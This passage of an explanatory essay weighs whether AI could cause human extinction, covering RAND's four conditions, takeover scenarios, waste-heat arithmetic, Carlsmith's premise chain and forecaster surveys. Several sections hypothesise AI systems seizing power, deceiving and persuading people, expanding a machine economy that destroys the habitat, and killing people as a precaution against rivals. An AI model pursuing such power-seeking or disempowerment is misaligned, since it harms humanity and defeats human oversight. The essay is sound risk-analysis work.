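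| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine | Protecting itself and gaining a bargaining chip |
| Individuals | Small groups use simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack with AI | Killing everyone |
| The AI | AI systems seize power, build an economy that needs no people, then harvest all living things | Materials and fuel for new machines |

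Only the individuals clearly want everyone dead from the start. Critch and Tsimerman call a case intentional if somebody meant to kill at least some people. This follows the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who tries to shoot one person and kills another is still a murderer. RAND's condition is stricter because it requires an intent to cause extinction. The stories about states and institutions would therefore contradict RAND if they ended in extinction, but Critch and Tsimerman also count outcomes in which "almost all" humans die. Some people survive both the drone war and the disease, and neither story covers what happens to them.

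The stories in which machines take over the land are a more serious challenge to RAND, because survivors would have nowhere to live. Critch and Tsimerman classify the harvesting of all living things as intentional, but it could equally be a side effect, since the AI systems treat people much as a logging company treats the insects in a tree.

Intent also affects how people can prevent a disaster, which is why *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes it among seven properties of a risk. A company that checks its customers' identities may stop a terrorist from using its model, but the check would not prevent an accident. For accidents, the paper recommends investigating failures and holding companies accountable.

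### Removing rivals and using up the habitat

An AI might kill people because they were in the way of some other goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that having more resources and continuing to run could help a system with many tasks, so it might seek both without any hostility. The paper adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power.

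Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. An AI could therefore decide to kill people as a precaution. It would then have the objective RAND requires, but only as a means to another goal.

An AI could prevent competition by taking away people's computers and chip factories, so it would have little reason to hunt down herders who had never owned a computer. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page by the educational project AISafety.info, accepts that people in remote places might pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilization, but argues that they would die anyway from the side effects of the AI's growth. An explosion affects a limited area and a pandemic runs out of people to infect, but a machine economy could keep expanding until it had used most of the planet. It might cover the land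 with factories and power stations, or take the Earth apart for materials.

The page also mentions waste heat, which gives a rough idea of how much growth this would require. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines released another 12,000 terawatts, or 600 times as much as people use now, each square metre of the planet would receive about 24 extra watts on average. The climate warms by roughly 0.8°C for each extra watt per square metre, on the IPCC's central estimate, which implies warming of

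24 × 0.8 ≈ 19°C.

Parts of Antarctica might still be habitable. Two more doublings, to 2,400 times today's energy use, would probably leave nowhere for people to live, though such simple estimates become unreliable with that much heat. Reaching that level from today would take about 11 doublings. Energy use has typically grown by 2% a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 400 years. It would take about 11 years with a machine economy that doubled every year, as in Binder's first estimate.

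The energy would have to come mainly from nuclear reactions or from space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The AI would also need to keep its own machines cool, and might move its factories into space before the Earth became this hot. So indifference alone could cause extinction, but only if the AI expanded far beyond what it needed to take over the world and had no reason to protect people.

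### Why an AI might leave people alone

The same expansion could make it easier for an AI to spare people. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might then be enough for it to spare them.

Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024 with an example about the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. A similar fraction of Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that to any stranger who asked, but it doesn't follow that he would. Many rich people, however, give small shares of their money to causes that bring them no profit, such as protecting pandas. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would care about people at all. Training on human writing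 might or might not give it a little of that concern. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that people could live if the AI cared slightly about them, "perhaps as a result of some sort of deal".

An AI would also give up the most by sparing people early on, just when it was deciding what to do with them. An AI that already had factories on Mercury and in the asteroid belt would give up little by sparing the Earth. A new superintelligence would have only the Earth to work with, and avoiding harm to people there could slow its growth considerably. People would also pose a greater threat to it at that stage.

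Another reason economists give for expecting peace is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI's robots can make 100 circuit boards or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make one board or ten meals. The robots give up one board for each meal they make, but the person gives up only a tenth of a board. Both sides can gain if the person cooks and trades meals for the robots' boards.

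But the robots would never give more than one board for a meal, and that may not be enough to live on. If the field that feeds the cook could earn the robots more than the cook's work saves them, they would gain more by taking the field. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and lorries took over their work. They didn't die out, partly because people liked them.

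The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make enforceable contracts, so that they would have more to lose from a conflict. This could work while AI systems still needed human partners and courts, but it would do less to restrain an AI that could take whatever it wanted. The proposal also conflicts with the limits on AI ownership that Kulveit and colleagues recommend to protect people's economic power.

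### When an AI has no need to hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND focused on the wrong difficulty, because an AI that had already taken control would not need to kill everyone quickly. It could spend centuries looking for isolated communities, or order one group of people to make weapons under a pretext and use them on everyone else.

An AI might not have to kill anyone to cause human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling birth rates out of their stories because they concentrate on killing, which is more abrupt. If an AI ruler kept births at one child per woman, each generation would be about half as large as the one before. Reducing 8.3 billion people to 5,000 would take about 21 generations, or a little over 600 years. A total ban on births would take little more than a century, if the AI could enforce it everywhere.

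This is a good answer to objections about speed and secrecy if the AI has lasting control of the whole planet. An AI that ruled most countries but faced rebels or rival AI systems would still have reasons to hurry. RAND's condition that an AI must survive without human support would also apply eventually, although the AI could prepare for it openly.

The Observatory's argument shows that permanent disempowerment would remove most of the practical obstacles to extinction, but not that extinction would follow. An AI in permanent control could leave people alone for billions of years, even though it could kill everyone at any point in that time.

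It may seem that even a small risk must eventually catch up with people over such a long time. If an AI ruler had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, independently of other years, the chance over 1,000 years would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

But the risk might not repeat like this. If the AI's aims were stable, the outcome would depend mostly on whether they included keeping people alive. An AI with that aim would protect people every year, but without it, everyone might die in the first few decades. Repeated risks would matter more if the AI's aims drifted or if AI systems kept replacing one another.

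### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to turn such an argument into a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
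|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and understands the effects of having power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
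| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both that figure and his earlier one are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced so much since then. They are also estimates of disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe, rather than of extinction, since none of his premises says that everyone dies.

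Splitting the argument into steps helps people find where they disagree, but does not make them agree. Reviewers who considered the same premises gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Soares, who gave the highest figure, thought the method itself pushed the answer down. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and ten steps at 80% each come to only about 11%. The chain may also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Listing the steps is still useful, because a single vivid story can make people forget how many things have to go wrong.

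### What forecasters and researchers have estimated

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made predictions, debated them in teams and revised them. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

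Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians were about 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for this kind of catastrophe is only a rough guide, but it suggests that both groups thought most such catastrophes would leave survivors. A participant quoted in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people.

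Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. This error is a reason to trust their views on AI capabilities less, but it has little bearing on whether anyone would survive in remote places.

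In a later project, sceptical forecasters and people worried about AI spent weeks discussing why they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Their median estimates of a very bad outcome involving AI within the next 1,000 years were much closer, at around 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, so much of their disagreement was about how soon a disaster might happen.

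Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher figures than the tournament did, but they usually ask about a broader outcome. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the result is robust because different wordings produced similar answers. But the version that got 10% asked only about a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, while one that got 5% covered any disaster caused by AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two versions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the mismatch suggests that the answers were rough impressions.

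About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The 5% figure could be right even if the critics are right about priorities.

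The newest estimates come from a wide range of people. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, answered a survey in February. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions about major harm from AI between 19 May and 10 June, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. Hubinger gave his estimate in a post on 9 September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed it on the BBC's Newsnight the same day, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

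| Who | Exact event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same | Median 70% |
| Hubinger, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
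| Hinton, 9 September 2026 | The same | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

These figures can't be averaged, because they describe different events. An accident that killed 50 people would count for the expert panel but would be far from extinction. The summit figure includes futures in which nobody dies, and people who go to such a summit are presumably more worried than most. In 2022 superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than the experts, but in 2026 they were slightly more likely than the experts to expect a smaller disaster. So their doubts about extinction don't seem to come from a belief that AI is harmless.

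Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the tournament's estimates, even though it covers a much shorter period. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. The AI experts' 3%, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.04% a year, roughly one twenty-seventh of Hubinger's rate. His main worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. His estimate therefore depends heavily on such a system arriving soon.

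Estimates from other well-known people vary even more. Axios reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of "doom" at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction.

### Combining the four conditions

RAND's four conditions show how much such figures can depend on assumptions about what causes what. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that an AI will have the objective of extinction, and also a 30% chance that it will meet each of the other conditions: controlling key physical systems, persuading and deceiving people, and surviving without human support. If all four are independent, the chance that it meets them all is

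0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%.

But an AI that could take control of physical systems would probably also be good at the other two tasks. Suppose that its chances of persuading people and of surviving without them both rise to 80% once it has that control. The result is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 5.8%,

about seven times as high. The separate probabilities may still all be 30%. For example, if an AI with physical control has an 80% chance of being persuasive enough, and one without it has a chance of about 9%, then the overall chance is still about 30%. Somebody who knew only the four separate figures could not tell whether the answer should be 0.8% or 5.8%. If a single cause produced either all four conditions or none of them, it would be 30%.

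The most obvious shared cause is general ability. Another is human choice, since a government that let an AI run its factories and armed forces would bring it closer to both physical control and self-sufficiency. The objective is less likely to share these causes, because an AI can be highly capable without having any objective that involves killing people. The overall figure in this example therefore could not rise above 30%, however capable the AI became.

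Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee success, so the chance of deliberate extinction would be lower than 5.8%. But an AI that destroyed people's habitat as a side effect would not need the objective of killing everyone. If that route had a 3% chance and the deliberate one had the full 5.8%, the chance of extinction by either would be between 5.8% and 8.8%. It would be 8.8% if the two could never occur in the same future, and 5.8% if the habitat route were open only in futures where the AI would have killed everyone deliberately anyway. An additional route may therefore add very little to the total if it needs the same unlikely things as the others.

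This example uses only invented inputs and is meant to show that people can agree on every separate step and still disagree greatly about extinction.

### Why critics call the numbers unscientific

Forecasters have no past cases of superintelligence on which to base their estimates. Vermeer writes that his team doubted whether extinction probabilities were useful for making policy, and Axios found that there is no scientific way to determine them. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

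He said on Newsnight that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. But he also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. If so, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1% and still find 10% reasonable. His remarks make more sense as a warning against confidence that the risk is small.

Waiting to see what happens would not settle the matter either. Suppose that somebody is equally inclined to believe Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% for the next ten years. If humanity survives, the probability that the sceptic was right rises only to

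0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

Survival is the more likely outcome in both forecasts, so it would be little evidence against either. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare them. This problem is more specific than the complaint that an unspecified plan can't be falsified, because it would remain even if everyone described their scenarios in detail.

People who defend estimating the odds of extinction usually argue that governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing it with or without a number. A minister who does nothing is acting as if the risk were small or impossible to reduce, and a stated figure at least lets others question the reasoning behind it. This is a fair argument for giving an estimate, but a single figure such as 10% hides how little evidence there is. A range would be more honest, and the spread of estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers shows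 how wide it might have to be.

Some researchers examine the steps without estimating an overall probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps how a hazard, such as a model that can help people make weapons, could lead to an event and then to harm. This makes it easier to see where someone could interrupt the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence for each step. Showing that an AI can break into a power company, for example, doesn't show that the blackout would spread or that it would kill everyone. The paper also describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, with the caveat that there is no agreed way to measure either.

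Forecasters can test their judgment on some of the earlier steps. By the end of 2050, it will be clear whether AI has caused an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so researchers can score the panel's forecasts of 62% and 70%. A good score would be useful evidence of a forecaster's judgment about AI accidents, but much weaker evidence of their judgment about extinction, which also depends on what happens to the last few thousand people.
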